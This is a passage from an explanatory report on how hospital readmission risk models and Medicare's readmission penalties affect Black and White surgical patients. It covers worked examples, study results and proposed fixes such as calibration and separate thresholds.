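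Choosing patients by how much they are expected to benefit could send either more or less help to Black patients. A nurse's call may help a patient more than most patients if her extra risk comes from having nobody to ask about a wound, but if it comes from advanced illness, she may end up in Mr Hale's position. The 2020 analysis didn't include race as an input, but it found smaller benefits for patients who were more acutely ill at discharge, and for some of them the program seemed to raise the chance of readmission. That increase isn't necessarily harmful, since a nurse who hears worrying symptoms should send the patient back to the hospital.

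### Too few places, and staff who overrule the score

A program's effect also depends on how many patients it can reach. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* simulates a program whose staff can see only a limited number of patients and prevent 10% of the readmissions among them. The 10% is meant to be cautious, since the average in earlier studies cited by the paper was 18%.

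Among the 2,000 surgical patients, such a program would barely narrow the racial gap if it cut readmissions by 10% among the patients it helped. The model flagged 90 Black patients and 78 White patients who would return. If the hospital could help everyone it flagged, it would prevent 9 readmissions among Black patients and about 8 among White patients, and the gap would shrink from 2.0 percentage points to 1.9. If it had only 300 places for the 601 flagged patients and filled them at random, it would prevent about 4 or 5 readmissions in each group, and the gap would hardly change. Even with an 18% effect and a place for everyone flagged, the gap would still be 1.8 points.

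Filling the places from the highest score down amounts to raising the threshold. It directs a larger share of the calls to patients who will be readmitted, but it favors patients like Mr Hale over patients like Mrs Pryor.

Staff may also overrule the score. Kaiser's software enrolls patients automatically, but under its rules the most intensive calls go to patients who lack social support as well as to those at 45% risk or more. Such exceptions can correct for factors the score omits. Discretion can also work against Black patients. In the study of home health referrals at 31 hospitals, nurses referred fewer Black patients than White patients although they rated the two groups as equally ready to leave. If staff acted on 95% of flags for White patients and 80% for Black patients (both invented figures), about 265 of the 279 flagged White patients and 258 of the 322 flagged Black patients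 would get a call. The model's higher flagging rate for Black patients would then no longer bring them more help.

No study appears to have measured how often staff overrule readmission scores, or for which patients. The best evidence that Wang and colleagues cite in their checklist comes from criminal justice. Researchers gave judges written descriptions of defendants, some with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. When judges saw the estimate, the probability of incarceration fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Nurses deciding whom to call are in a very different position from judges, but the experiment shows that people who read a score can add their own bias.

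### Surgeons who avoid high-risk patients

The evidence that surgeons turn away high-risk patients concerns published death rates, not readmission scores. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of heart surgeons in New York, which publishes results for bypass surgery. In the survey, 66% said they would be less willing to do a bypass than to repair a torn aorta when the two patients had the same operative risk. The state didn't publish results for the aortic repair. Several studies in the review also found that high-risk patients in states with mandatory reporting were less likely to have procedures that restore blood flow to the heart.

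British surgeons have faced similar pressure. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes how The Guardian used freedom of information law to obtain and publish individual surgeons' death rates, some not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

A surgeon could respond to a readmission score in the same way, especially before a planned hip or knee replacement, which is easy to postpone and counts towards Medicare's penalty. But no study appears to have tested whether surgeons do this, and they may have less reason to, because a death damages a surgeon's reputation far more than a readmission does.

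A high score before surgery can also lead to better preparation. *Prescriptive analytics for reducing 30-day hospital readmissions after general surgery* uses a model to choose which patients should have a blood transfusion before their operation to treat anemia, a low red-cell count. The estimated drop in readmissions comes from the model, not from observed patient outcomes. Anemia is often a sign of another illness, so a transfusion may correct the blood count without removing the reason the patient was likely to return.

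### How decisions shape the next training data

Hospitals retrain models on newer records, which reflect what staff did with the old scores. Suppose a patient's risk is 27% without help, and calls lower it by 3 points, the average effect estimated for Kaiser's program. Records of patients like her will show that 24% return. A model retrained on those records, with no input for the calls, will give the next such patient a score of 24%, just below Kaiser's threshold, and she will get no calls. Kaiser's original model avoids this problem because its training data came from 2010 to 2013, before the program existed. If a program helps more Black patients, retraining that ignores its effect could hide more of their risk.

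A similar problem arises when hospitals use scores to decide when patients go home. Mrs Ellis left hospital on March 3 and returned with an abscess. Her record shows what happened next, but not whether two more days on the ward would have prevented the readmission. If a hospital always sends a certain kind of patient home early, its records can't show how such patients do after a longer stay.

Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, built a mathematical model of this loop. Each type of patient has a risk curve, which gives the chance of readmission after a stay of ℓ days. In its simplest form it is

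ln[r(ℓ) / (1 − r(ℓ))] = b₀ + b₁ℓ

where r(ℓ) is the risk, b₀ sets its starting level and b₁ is negative, so each extra day lowers it. In one of the researchers' artificial examples, the risk is 70% after one day and 30% after eight, the longest stay allowed. The curve then passes through 53% on day 4 and 47% on day 5.

The hospital doesn't know the curve and has to estimate it from its own discharges. Suppose it sends patients home as soon as their estimated risk falls below 50%. If the estimate is right, everyone goes home on day 5. The records then show the risk only on day 5, and many different curves fit that one point. If the hospital starts with a wrong idea of how much a longer stay helps one group, retraining may never correct it.

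Liu's team studied an alternative in which the hospital sets a target for the number of occupied beds. Each morning, staff rank patients by how much their estimated risk would fall if they stayed longer, and discharge those with the least to gain until they reach the target. If the target is 30, six patients go home when there are 36, but when there are 28, only those who have reached the eight-day limit leave. Similar patients therefore leave earlier in busy weeks than in quiet ones. The researchers prove that the records will eventually include every length of stay for every type of patient, so repeated retraining leads to the true curve even from a biased start.

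### Results for one simulated hospital

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues simulated a hospital using records of 17,947 patients in Indiana, 1,554 of them Black. The records were not limited to surgical or Medicare patients. The starting model was deliberately biased to understate Black patients' risk and how much they would gain from a longer stay. The researchers retrained it every 60 days, 50 times in all, over about eight simulated years.

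The table compares the bed target with two threshold rules, one fixed and one that changes with how full the hospital is. The fixed-threshold column uses whichever threshold did best on each measure. The last two rows convert the published costs into percentage points of readmission risk. "Avoidable" risk is the part that a full eight-day stay would have removed.

| At the end of the simulation (percentage points) | Bed target | Fixed threshold | Changing threshold |
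|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in estimated risk | 9.2 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| Difference in error between Black and White patients | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gap in avoidable risk at discharge (White patients higher) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Gap in total risk at discharge (Black patients higher) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The first row gives the paper's main result, a learning error 24% to 25% lower than under the threshold rules. The third gives its other headline figure, cost disparities that were 38% to 63% smaller. (The body of the paper has larger reductions, 32% and at least 57%, which don't match the abstract.)

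White patients went home with more avoidable risk than Black patients, and the bed target reduced the cost disparity by narrowing that difference. Black patients' total risk remained higher than White patients', and this gap was larger under the bed target than under either threshold rule, though chance could explain the increase. The model's estimates became more accurate for both groups, but the difference in accuracy between them stayed the same, even though the paper's introduction lists smaller disparities in prediction error among its findings.

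Ranking patients by how much they would gain from a longer stay may help explain this. Liu's team suggests that Black patients may benefit less from extra days in hospital because they have less access to care afterwards. If so, a hospital that follows the rule will tend to send them home sooner. That is efficient if the hospital can offer only beds, but a home visit might help those patients more than either an early discharge or a longer stay.

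The proof depends on patients arriving at random. If the same number of patients came every day, the hospital could settle into a routine in which one group never stayed past a certain day, and the bias would persist. The estimated curve must also have the right mathematical form, or the hospital must give extra weight to lengths of stay it rarely observes. The simulation leaves out doctors' judgment, which in practice affects both who stays and who returns. Doctors often keep patients longer because they look unwell, so in real records a long stay can appear to raise the risk of readmission.

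Because doctors also use their own judgment, few real hospitals discharge patients strictly by a score, so their records probably already contain more variety than the threshold rules produced in the simulation. The bed target's variety also has a drawback, because the patients who go home early in a busy week bear the extra risk from which the model learns.

### When biased decisions do not produce the same bias

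Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it. Their example is police searches, where officers record whether a pedestrian was carrying something illegal only if they search him. Suppose they search White pedestrians only when they behave suspiciously, but search almost every Black pedestrian. The searches of Black pedestrians will then include many innocent people and find illegal items less often. A model trained on these searches will therefore predict a lower risk for Black pedestrians, and the prediction will fall further the more biased the officers are.

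Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it also occurs when a biased decision keeps people out of the data. Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 White patients have identical diagnosis codes. In each group, 50 are robust, with a 10% risk of readmission, and 50 are frail, with a 20% risk. Surgeons can see who is frail, but the codes don't record it. If surgeons operate on all the White patients, 15% are readmitted. If they operate on the 50 robust Black patients but only 10 of the frail ones, 7 of 60 are readmitted, or about 12%. A model that includes race will rate Black patients as safer, and a hospital that used it to select patients for surgery would accept more of the Black patients its surgeons had been turning down.

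Lasater and colleagues suspected this kind of selection in their surgical data. It wouldn't mislead a follow-up program as long as surgeons kept choosing patients the same way, because 12% is the correct average for the Black patients who have surgery. But if surgeons began to accept frail Black patients, the model would underestimate their risk and some wouldn't get a follow-up call.

Reversal occurs only if the decision-maker knows something that the records leave out and the model can use race or infer it from other inputs. If either condition fails, the effect can be in either direction. The recorded outcome must also be accurate for everyone in the data.

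The bias does carry over if developers train the model to predict the human decision itself, or if they count missing outcomes as zero. Rambachan and Roth confirmed both patterns using records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. As they made the simulated searches more biased, the model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half when it learned only from people whom officers had searched. It placed more of them there when it learned to predict the search itself or when missing outcomes were counted as zero.

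Readmission records resemble the case in which missing outcomes count as zero, because a patient wrongly sent home from the emergency department gets the same label as one who recovered. If doctors are reluctant to admit Black patients, a model trained on those records would score these patients too low, and a program that followed the scores would offer them too few calls.

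## How Medicare's penalty formula treats hospitals that serve more Black patients

Hospitals use readmission models to choose patients for follow-up, and Medicare also uses one to set payments. Since October 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than the model predicts. The cut can reach 3% and applies to a hospital's base payments for all its traditional Medicare patients, including those who were not readmitted.

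The program covers four medical conditions (heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease) and two kinds of surgery (coronary bypass and planned first-time hip or knee replacement). Maryland's hospitals are exempt from the cuts because of an agreement between the state and CMS.

### The two-level model

For each condition or operation, CMS fits a logistic regression with an extra term for the hospital:

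ln[p / (1 − p)] = μ + ω + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is a patient's chance of readmission, and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or a diagnosis. The constant μ sets the level for an average hospital, and ω is the hospital's own effect, which is positive if its patients are readmitted more often than similar patients elsewhere. At the second level, the model assumes that the values of ω across all hospitals follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width.

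CMS then adds up the readmission risks of a hospital's patients twice, once with the hospital's own ω and once with ω set to zero. The first total is the predicted number of readmissions. The second is the expected number, which is how many of the same patients would be readmitted after treatment at an average hospital. The excess readmission ratio is the predicted number divided by the expected number.

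The predicted number differs from the actual count because the model allows for luck. Suppose a hospital replaces 100 hips and knees, each patient has a 5% risk at an average hospital, and 10 patients return. The raw ratio is 10/5, or 2. But 10 returns among 100 patients could easily be bad luck, so the model pulls the hospital's effect towards zero. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.22 (an invented figure), ω is about 0.2, the predicted number is about 6, and the ratio is 1.2. A hospital with 100 returns among 1,000 such patients has the same raw ratio, but its larger sample is stronger evidence, so its ratio is about 1.76. CMS's *New Stratified Methodology Hospital-Level Impact File User Guide* (2017) calls the predicted number "reliability-adjusted" for this reason.

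This protects small hospitals from large penalties due to chance, but it can also make a small hospital with a real problem look nearly average for years.

### From the ratio to the penalty

Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2024 Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023) sets out the calculation in eight steps, which come down to one formula:

payment cut = sum over the six measures of (ratio − threshold) × share of payments

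The share of payments is the part of the hospital's basic Medicare payments that comes from that condition or operation. A measure counts toward the sum only if the hospital had at least 25 eligible discharges for it and a ratio above the threshold. Until fiscal year 2018, the threshold was 1 for every hospital.

Suppose joint replacements account for 2% of the first hospital's basic payments, which total $40 million a year. With a ratio of 1.2 and a threshold of 1, the cut is 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%, so the hospital loses $160,000 that year. A ratio of 0.9 for bypass surgery would neither add to that cut nor reduce it.

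The cut depends on the ratio rather than the number of extra readmissions. A ratio of 1.2 means one extra readmission per 100 patients when 5% normally return, but four when 20% do. If the hospital receives the same payments in both cases, it loses the same amount. Each extra readmission therefore costs a hospital most after operations with low readmission rates, such as joint replacement.

### What the model leaves out

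The x terms describe age, sex and illness, but not race, income, dual eligibility or whether anyone at home can help. If Black patients return more often for reasons the diagnosis codes don't record, hospitals with more Black patients will have higher ratios.

A hospital could be penalized for joint replacements simply because it treats more Black patients. In the four-state study of planned hip and knee replacements, 7.5% of Black patients and 5.6% of White patients were readmitted, and adjusting for recorded illness did not shrink the gap. About 5% of Medicare joint replacements are on Black patients, so the average readmission rate would be about 5.7%. A large hospital where half the patients are Black, and where patients of each race are readmitted as often as they are elsewhere, would have a rate of 6.55% and a ratio of about 1.15. With the same payments as in the example above and a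 threshold of 1, it would lose 0.3%, or $120,000 a year.

*Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in Surgery May Disproportionately Affect Minority-serving Hospitals* (2015) raised a similar concern about bypass surgery before CMS added it to the program. Using the records of 255,250 Medicare patients who had a bypass between 2008 and 2010, it projected that penalties could fall more heavily on minority-serving hospitals. The projection assumed the single national threshold used at that time, so it does not describe the penalties hospitals face now.

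The first penalties Medicare imposed, which covered only medical conditions, fell more often on hospitals that treated Black patients. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues report in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) that Medicare penalised 68% of eligible hospitals in fiscal year 2013. Those hospitals had treated about 83% of the Black patients in the study and 70% to 73% of the White patients, depending on the condition.

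### Whether to adjust for poverty or race

If CMS added race to its model, the expected rate at the half-Black hospital would rise from 5.7% to 6.55%, the ratio would fall to 1, and the penalty would disappear. Whether that would be fair depends on why Black patients return more often, which the readmission records don't show. If they lack help at home, the current formula penalizes the hospital for a problem it did not create. If hospitals everywhere give Black patients worse instructions or less follow-up, the adjusted model's expected rate would include the readmissions that result, and no hospital would lose money for them.

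A similar argument applies to poverty. *Impact of Hospital Readmissions Reduction Initiatives on Vulnerable Populations*, a report for CMS by Mills, Gaiser and colleagues (2020), found that 19.4% of traditional Medicare patients who also qualified for Medicaid (dual eligibility) were readmitted in 2016, compared with 12.3% of those who did not. These rates are unadjusted and include nonsurgical patients. A model that included dual eligibility would predict more readmissions at hospitals with more poor patients.

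Supporters of adjusting the penalties for socioeconomic status argue that a hospital that loses revenue has less to spend on nurses and home visits, which could raise its readmission rate further. According to the American Hospital Association, the researchers who studied bowel surgery at California's minority-serving hospitals argued that CMS should take patients' circumstances into account. A study led by Andrew Gonzalez at the Regenstrief Institute found that including socioeconomic status in the calculation would reduce penalties for safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients.

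Opponents worry about hiding poor care, and the report by Mills and colleagues partly supports them. Black patients were more likely to go to hospitals with low quality ratings, and readmission rates ranged from 11.5% at five-star hospitals to 17.8% at one-star hospitals. If poor patients also tend to use worse hospitals, part of the difference that a model attributes to poverty may come from the hospitals. But this evidence is partly circular, because the star ratings count readmissions.

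### Comparing hospitals with similar patients

Congress chose a compromise in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has sorted hospitals into five similarly sized groups by the share of their Medicare stays, including Medicare Advantage stays, that are for patients who also have full Medicaid benefits. For each measure, a hospital's threshold is now its group's median ratio instead of 1.

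The grouping does not change the ratio, which CMS still publishes. A hospital with many poor patients therefore has the same published result but can lose less money. If the median for joint replacement is 1.02 in the group with the most poor patients, the hospital with a ratio of 1.2 would lose $144,000 there instead of $160,000. If it were in the group with the fewest poor patients and the median there was 0.98, it would lose $176,000. DataGen (2025), a company that analyses hospital payments, confirms that groups with more dual-eligible patients tend to have more lenient thresholds.

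The law also requires Medicare to save the same total as under the old method, so CMS multiplies every hospital's cut by a common factor. As a result, reducing the cuts for some hospitals increases them for others.

The change moved modest amounts of money. RevCycleIntelligence's *Stratifying Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Improved Equity* describes a study in which the change lowered penalties for safety-net hospitals, rural hospitals and those that serve racial minorities. Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019) reports a comparison of 3,049 hospitals before and after the change, grouped by their share of dual-eligible patients. That share averaged 9.5% in the lowest group and 44.7% in the highest. Total penalties rose by $12.3 million in the lowest group, or roughly $20,000 per hospital, and fell by $22.4 million in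 the highest, or roughly $37,000 per hospital. The largest increase for a single hospital was $225,000, and the largest decrease was over $436,000.

By fiscal year 2026, average penalties in the highest and lowest groups were almost equal, at 0.33% and 0.35%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*. This is largely due to the formula's design. Each group has its own median, so about half the eligible hospitals in every group must exceed it on each measure, whatever the quality of their care. With six measures, few large hospitals avoid a penalty. If the measures were unrelated, a hospital that qualified for all six would have a 1 in 64 chance of avoiding one. In practice, 21.8% of hospitals had no penalty in 2026, 70.1% had a penalty below 1%, and 8.1% had a penalty of 1% or more.

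Grouping hospitals by poverty does not remove the effect of race. Two hospitals with the same share of dual-eligible patients have the same threshold, even if most patients at one are Black and most at the other are White. In Lasater's research on joint replacement, adjusting for patients' socioeconomic status and hospitals' finances reduced Black patients' extra readmissions only from 40% to 30%. This suggests that the hospital with more Black patients would still tend to have the higher readmission ratio and the larger penalty.

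### Whether penalties changed the gap

Penalties could narrow the racial gap in readmissions by pushing hospitals to improve follow-up for the patients most likely to be readmitted. They could also widen it by taking money from the hospitals that treat the most Black patients, or by drawing staff away from patients whose readmissions do not count toward the penalty.

In *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates*, Chaiyachati, Qi and Werner (2018) looked for both effects in 58.2 million discharges of traditional Medicare patients aged 65 or over from 2007 to 2015, covering almost every kind of illness or operation. They defined safety-net hospitals as the quarter of hospitals in each state with the highest share of Medicaid patients. The gaps below are calculated from their published rates, which compare Black and White patients at the same hospital and adjust for age, illness and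 dual eligibility.

| Adjusted gap (points) | Safety-net hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Spring 2010, after Congress created the program | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Autumn 2012, when penalties began | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Summer 2015 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The racial gap in readmissions narrowed sharply while hospitals were preparing for penalties, especially at safety-net hospitals. After the penalties began, it widened again at those hospitals by 0.04 percentage points per quarter (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07). Chaiyachati and colleagues found this widening among patients admitted for reasons other than the three medical conditions they treated as targets of the program, a group that includes surgical patients. They suggest that hospitals short of money may have moved resources towards the penalized conditions.

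*Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a 2022 review, cites the study as evidence of growing disparities at safety-net hospitals. That is true only from 2012 onwards. The gap in 2015 was still well below its 2007 level, and the trend after 2012 did not differ clearly from the trend before 2010. The very small gap in 2012 is an estimate from straight lines that the researchers fitted between fixed dates, so if the real gap that year was larger, the increase afterwards was smaller.

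A second study from 2018 also found that the gap narrowed most before the penalties began, and that minority-serving hospitals still faced more penalties (summarised in Mathias, 2018, *Medicare program linked to reduced readmission disparities between black, white patients*). Neither study can show what would have happened without the program, because almost every acute-care hospital was in it.

Surgery offers a better comparison because the program covers some operations and not others. *Comparison of Hospital Readmission After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Ramaswamy, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) used national data on patients with all kinds of insurance to compare hip and knee replacement with spinal surgery, which carries no penalty. After the program began, the readmission rate for joint replacement fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year (0.018 a month), while the rate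 for spinal surgery stayed constant. This suggests that penalties can reduce surgical readmissions, but the published results are not broken down by race.

### Deaths after discharge

A hospital can also lower its readmission rate by not readmitting sick patients. If hospitals did this to Black patients in particular, the recorded racial gap in readmissions would narrow while more of those patients died at home.

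Huckfeldt and colleagues tested this with about 6.5 million Medicare discharges after heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. They projected the trends from before April 2010 forward in a straight line and compared the projection with what happened once penalties were in force, up to November 2014. The table shows how far deaths within 30 days of discharge departed from the projection. A negative number in the last two columns means the outcome improved more for Black patients than for White patients at the same hospitals.

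| Change from projection (points) | Deaths, Black patients | Deaths, White patients | Difference in deaths (95% confidence interval) | Difference in readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −1.52 | 0.13 | −1.65 (−3.19 to −0.10) | 0.18 |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.37 (−1.08 to 0.34) | −1.55 |
| Pneumonia | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.54 (−1.66 to 0.59) | −1.33 |

Heart failure is the most useful test because readmissions fell significantly more among Black patients. Deaths did not rise more among them, though they probably would have if hospitals had been turning away many who needed a bed. However, the confidence interval is still consistent with deaths rising by up to 0.34 points more among Black patients, and a missed admission can harm patients without killing them.

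The drop in deaths after heart attacks is harder to credit to the program. It began before hospitals faced any penalty for deaths, and readmissions after heart attacks changed about equally in both groups. The result also depends on a trend staying linear for more than four years. The study did not select any of these patients because they had surgery, so it provides little evidence about operations such as joint replacement, where deaths after discharge are much rarer.

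### Bundled payment

Medicare has also tried a broader incentive called bundled payment, in which it sets a target price for a hospital stay and the care that follows. A hospital that keeps costs below the target receives part of the savings, and one that exceeds it has to pay money back. Readmissions are expensive, so hospitals have a reason to prevent them.

In *Changes in Racial Equity Associated With Participation in the Bundled Payments*, Hammond, Orav and colleagues (2022) studied a voluntary program that began in October 2018. It made hospitals responsible for the cost of 90-day episodes of care, each triggered by a hospital stay. They compared 826 participating hospitals with 2,016 others, using 6.7 million stays for 29 medical and surgical conditions. Before the program, 36.3% of Black patients and 29.6% of White patients at participating hospitals returned within 90 days.

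Under the program, that gap narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points per quarter relative to the trend at other hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the effect was real, it would reduce the 6.7-point gap by only about a quarter of a point in a year. The gap between Black and White patients in healthy days at home did narrow slightly. The study covers only the first year and pools surgery with conditions such as heart failure, so it could miss an effect on particular operations.

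The earlier mandatory scheme for joint replacement looks more promising. In Kim and colleagues' unadjusted figures, the gap shrank by 1.9 percentage points in areas with the scheme and by 0.8 points elsewhere, although the areas with the scheme started with a larger gap.

### Hospitals with equitable readmissions

The penalty formula does not compare readmission rates between groups of patients in the same hospital. A hospital can avoid a penalty even if its Black patients are readmitted far more often than its White patients, as long as its overall ratio is low enough.

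Katherine Nash and colleagues proposed a separate measure in 2024, described in HCPLive's *Few Hospitals Achieve Equitable Readmissions by Race, Insurance*. A hospital counted as equitable by race if its readmission rate for Black patients was no higher than the national median for that group and the gap between its rates for Black patients and other patients was narrow. Without the first condition, a hospital could pass by treating everyone equally badly. The researchers applied the same test to patients with dual eligibility.

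The researchers used Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure, which covers medical and surgical patients together, with data from July 2018 to June 2019. Of the eligible hospitals, 30% had equitable readmissions for Black patients and 17% for dual-eligible patients. These figures are less bleak than they seem because the first condition uses a median, so only about half of hospitals could have met it.

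The measure leaves out many hospitals, which is a more serious limit. Of 4,638 hospitals, 74% were eligible for the comparison by insurance but only 42% for the comparison by race. Hospitals that passed the comparison by race had a smaller share of Black patients than those that failed, with medians of 7.6% and 9.3%. If Medicare paid bonuses based on this measure, the bonuses would tend to go to hospitals with smaller shares of Black patients, and many hospitals with very few Black patients would not be judged.

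### The rules in December 2026

The program's new payment cuts took effect on October 1, 2026, the start of fiscal year 2027. They are the first based on patients in both traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) lists the file with each hospital's final figure. The measures now use two years of data instead of three, but many hospitals will still have more patients in each measure. If half of a hospital's Medicare patients are in Medicare Advantage, two years of data on both groups include a third more patients than three years of data on traditional Medicare alone. The model pulls a hospital's ratio less strongly towards the average when the hospital has more patients.

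The change adds a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, because Black patients are more likely to have Medicare Advantage. It is unclear whether this will raise or lower penalties at hospitals that serve more Black patients. Medicare Advantage patients are readmitted less often overall, but the expected number of readmissions will reflect that too. BDO's *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS* explains that payments from Medicare Advantage plans do not enter the penalty calculation, so the money at stake still depends only on traditional Medicare.

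CMS has withdrawn several other policies aimed at disparities. Its fiscal year 2026 rule dropped a planned adjustment to a separate quality program, the hospital association AHA reports. The adjustment would have given extra points to hospitals that performed well while treating many dual-eligible patients. CMS removed three related reporting measures at the same time, according to ACDIS. One covered hospitals' commitment to health equity, and two covered screening patients for problems such as a lack of housing or transport. The screening results could have supplied some of the information about patients' circumstances that claims data lack. CMS still compares hospitals with similar shares of dual-eligible patients, because the law requires it.

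CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) adds readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the penalty calculation starting in fiscal year 2030. Hospitals will receive confidential estimates of the effect for two years before then. The same rule expands the mandatory bundled-payment program for joint replacement nationwide starting in January 2028.

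The most important change for surgical patients is the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), a mandatory bundled-payment program for hospitals in selected areas that began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2030. It covers joint replacement, hip fracture repair, spinal fusion, bypass surgery and major bowel operations. The target price includes the operation and care for 30 days after discharge.

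The penalty program does not cover colon surgery, so Mrs Ellis's return with an abscess does not affect her first hospital's penalty. But if that hospital is in TEAM, the cost of her second stay counts towards its total for the episode, even though another hospital admitted her. The first hospital could lose money because nobody checked her wound at home.

A health system could gain or lose an average of $14 million a year, according to one commentator quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes 2.6% hospital pay bump for FY2026*.

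TEAM could narrow the readmission gap if hospitals spend more on follow-up for the patients most likely to return. But it also gives hospitals a reason to avoid those patients, at least when surgery is planned. The program is in its first year, and no study appears to have measured its effect on Black and White patients separately.

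## Changes to models and rules that could reduce unequal treatment

A hospital that finds racial differences in its readmission model's errors can change the outcome the model predicts, the information it uses, or the way staff act on the scores. Little of the evidence for these changes comes from surgical patients. Some of the changes require the model to use patients' race. Researchers disagree about whether models should do this, and it may conflict with federal rules that changed in 2026.

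### A label closer to need

Readmission records omit patients who needed to be readmitted but weren't. Using their checklist, Wang and colleagues found the use of readmission as the predicted outcome potentially concerning in all four models they examined. They point out that hospital use depends on illness, but also on insurance, willingness to seek care and the resources of local hospitals.

Developers could widen the label to include emergency visits, observation stays and deaths as well as readmissions. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 needed inpatient care but the records showed only 14 readmissions. A wider label would add the two patients whom emergency departments sent home, the one kept for observation and the one who died, bringing the total to 18. It would still leave out the patient who never sought care and the one who went to a hospital outside the data.

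A label that counted emergency department visits as well as readmissions would probably show a larger racial gap after major surgery. In the three-state study of cancer operations, roughly 9.7% of Black patients and 8% of White patients went to an emergency department and then home. Adding these figures to the national readmission rates gives 24.5% and 20.8%, a gap of 3.7 percentage points instead of 2. These totals are too high because they count some patients twice, and the two sets of figures come from different operations.

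The drawback is that many emergency visits are for minor problems, which the model would learn to predict too. This matters less if the hospital uses the score to choose which patients a nurse should phone, since a call might prevent a visit for pain or a leaking stoma bag. Complications such as Mrs Ellis's abscess are a closer measure of medical need, but they appear in claims only if somebody diagnosed them. Deaths are easier to add, and the outcome LACE predicts already includes them.

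The best evidence that changing what a model predicts can change who gets help is the 2019 study of primary care patients. Black patients' share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled when the model predicted chronic illness instead of cost. No study appears to have tested a similar change in a surgical readmission model.

### Better inputs

A model can underestimate the risk of patients who have nobody to help them at home if its data don't include their circumstances. One inexpensive option is to add a neighbourhood deprivation index, which ranks small areas by measures such as income, education and housing. The hospital needs only the patient's address to look it up.

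But an index describes a patient's area rather than the patient. Wang and colleagues give the example of lending models that reject creditworthy applicants because of where they live. Similarly, a well-off patient in a poor area could get calls she doesn't need, and a poor patient in a rich area could get none. Adding an index may also improve accuracy only slightly, because medical patients from richer and poorer ZIP codes had similar readmission rates at the same hospitals.

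Whether a model should include area deprivation depends on the outcome it is trained to predict. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to leave out an input that is related to the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. If people in poor areas are sicker but spend less on care, the rule would exclude deprivation from a model of cost. It would probably allow deprivation in a model of readmission, because people in poor areas are both sicker and readmitted more often.

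A hospital would learn more by asking patients directly whether they have a regular doctor, a way to get to the hospital and someone who can change a dressing. Asking takes time, and older records would lack the answers, so the hospital would have to collect them for a year or two before it could train a model on them.

### Retraining and calibration

A model fitted elsewhere may wrongly weight local patients' characteristics. Wang and colleagues describe a kidney injury model that performed very well at the hospital that built it but worse at five others, where risk factors differed. Retraining on local records can correct this. In Maryland and Florida, retraining narrowed the racial difference in missed readmissions but did not eliminate it.

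A hospital that has few Black patients, or whose records omit readmissions to other hospitals, could pool its data with neighbouring hospitals before retraining its model. If it already has a follow-up program, it also needs to include which patients got calls in the training data.

Calibration within each group matches the average predicted risk to the actual readmission rate separately for Black patients and White patients. In logistic regression, developers can do this by adding a different constant to the log-odds, z, for each group.

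In the invented city with two hospitals, the model that used only a patient's hospital underestimated Black patients' average risk by 0.75 percentage points and overestimated White patients' average risk by the same amount. Adding 0.06 to z for Black patients and subtracting 0.07 from z for White patients corrects both averages.

| Patients | Actual rate | Original score | Score after calibration |
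|---|---|---|---|
| Black, North | 16% | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| Black, South | 12% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| White, North | 14% | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| White, South | 10% | 10.5% | 9.8% |

With a threshold of 12%, the correction changes nobody's care. White patients at North still get calls, and Black patients at South still don't. Scores that are correct on average can still be wrong for individuals, and fixing those errors would require better inputs.

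Calibration can also lower Black patients' scores. In the earlier example of patients with three emergency visits each, the model overestimated Black patients' risk, and if their scores were corrected, some of them would no longer get calls. That would be reasonable if the records were complete, but harmful if Black patients returned less often because hospitals had turned them away.

A hospital should check whether there is a problem before it makes this correction. The Veterans Affairs surgical model showed little sign of one.

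### Separate thresholds

A hospital can keep a model's risk scores unchanged and set separate thresholds for flagging Black and White patients, chosen so that the model misses the same share of patients who are readmitted in each group.

| Predicted risk | Black patients | Black patients who return | White patients | White patients who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 185 | 74 | 125 | 50 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
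| 15% | 40 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| About 8% | 735 | 60 | 795 | 64 |

With a single threshold of 20%, the model misses 45% of Black patients and 55% of White patients among those who are readmitted. That 10-point difference is close to the one for LACE in Maryland. The hospital could equalise the false negative rates without adding calls by raising the threshold to 25% for Black patients and lowering it to 15% for White patients.

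| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients flagged | 225 | 185 |
| White patients flagged | 165 | 205 |
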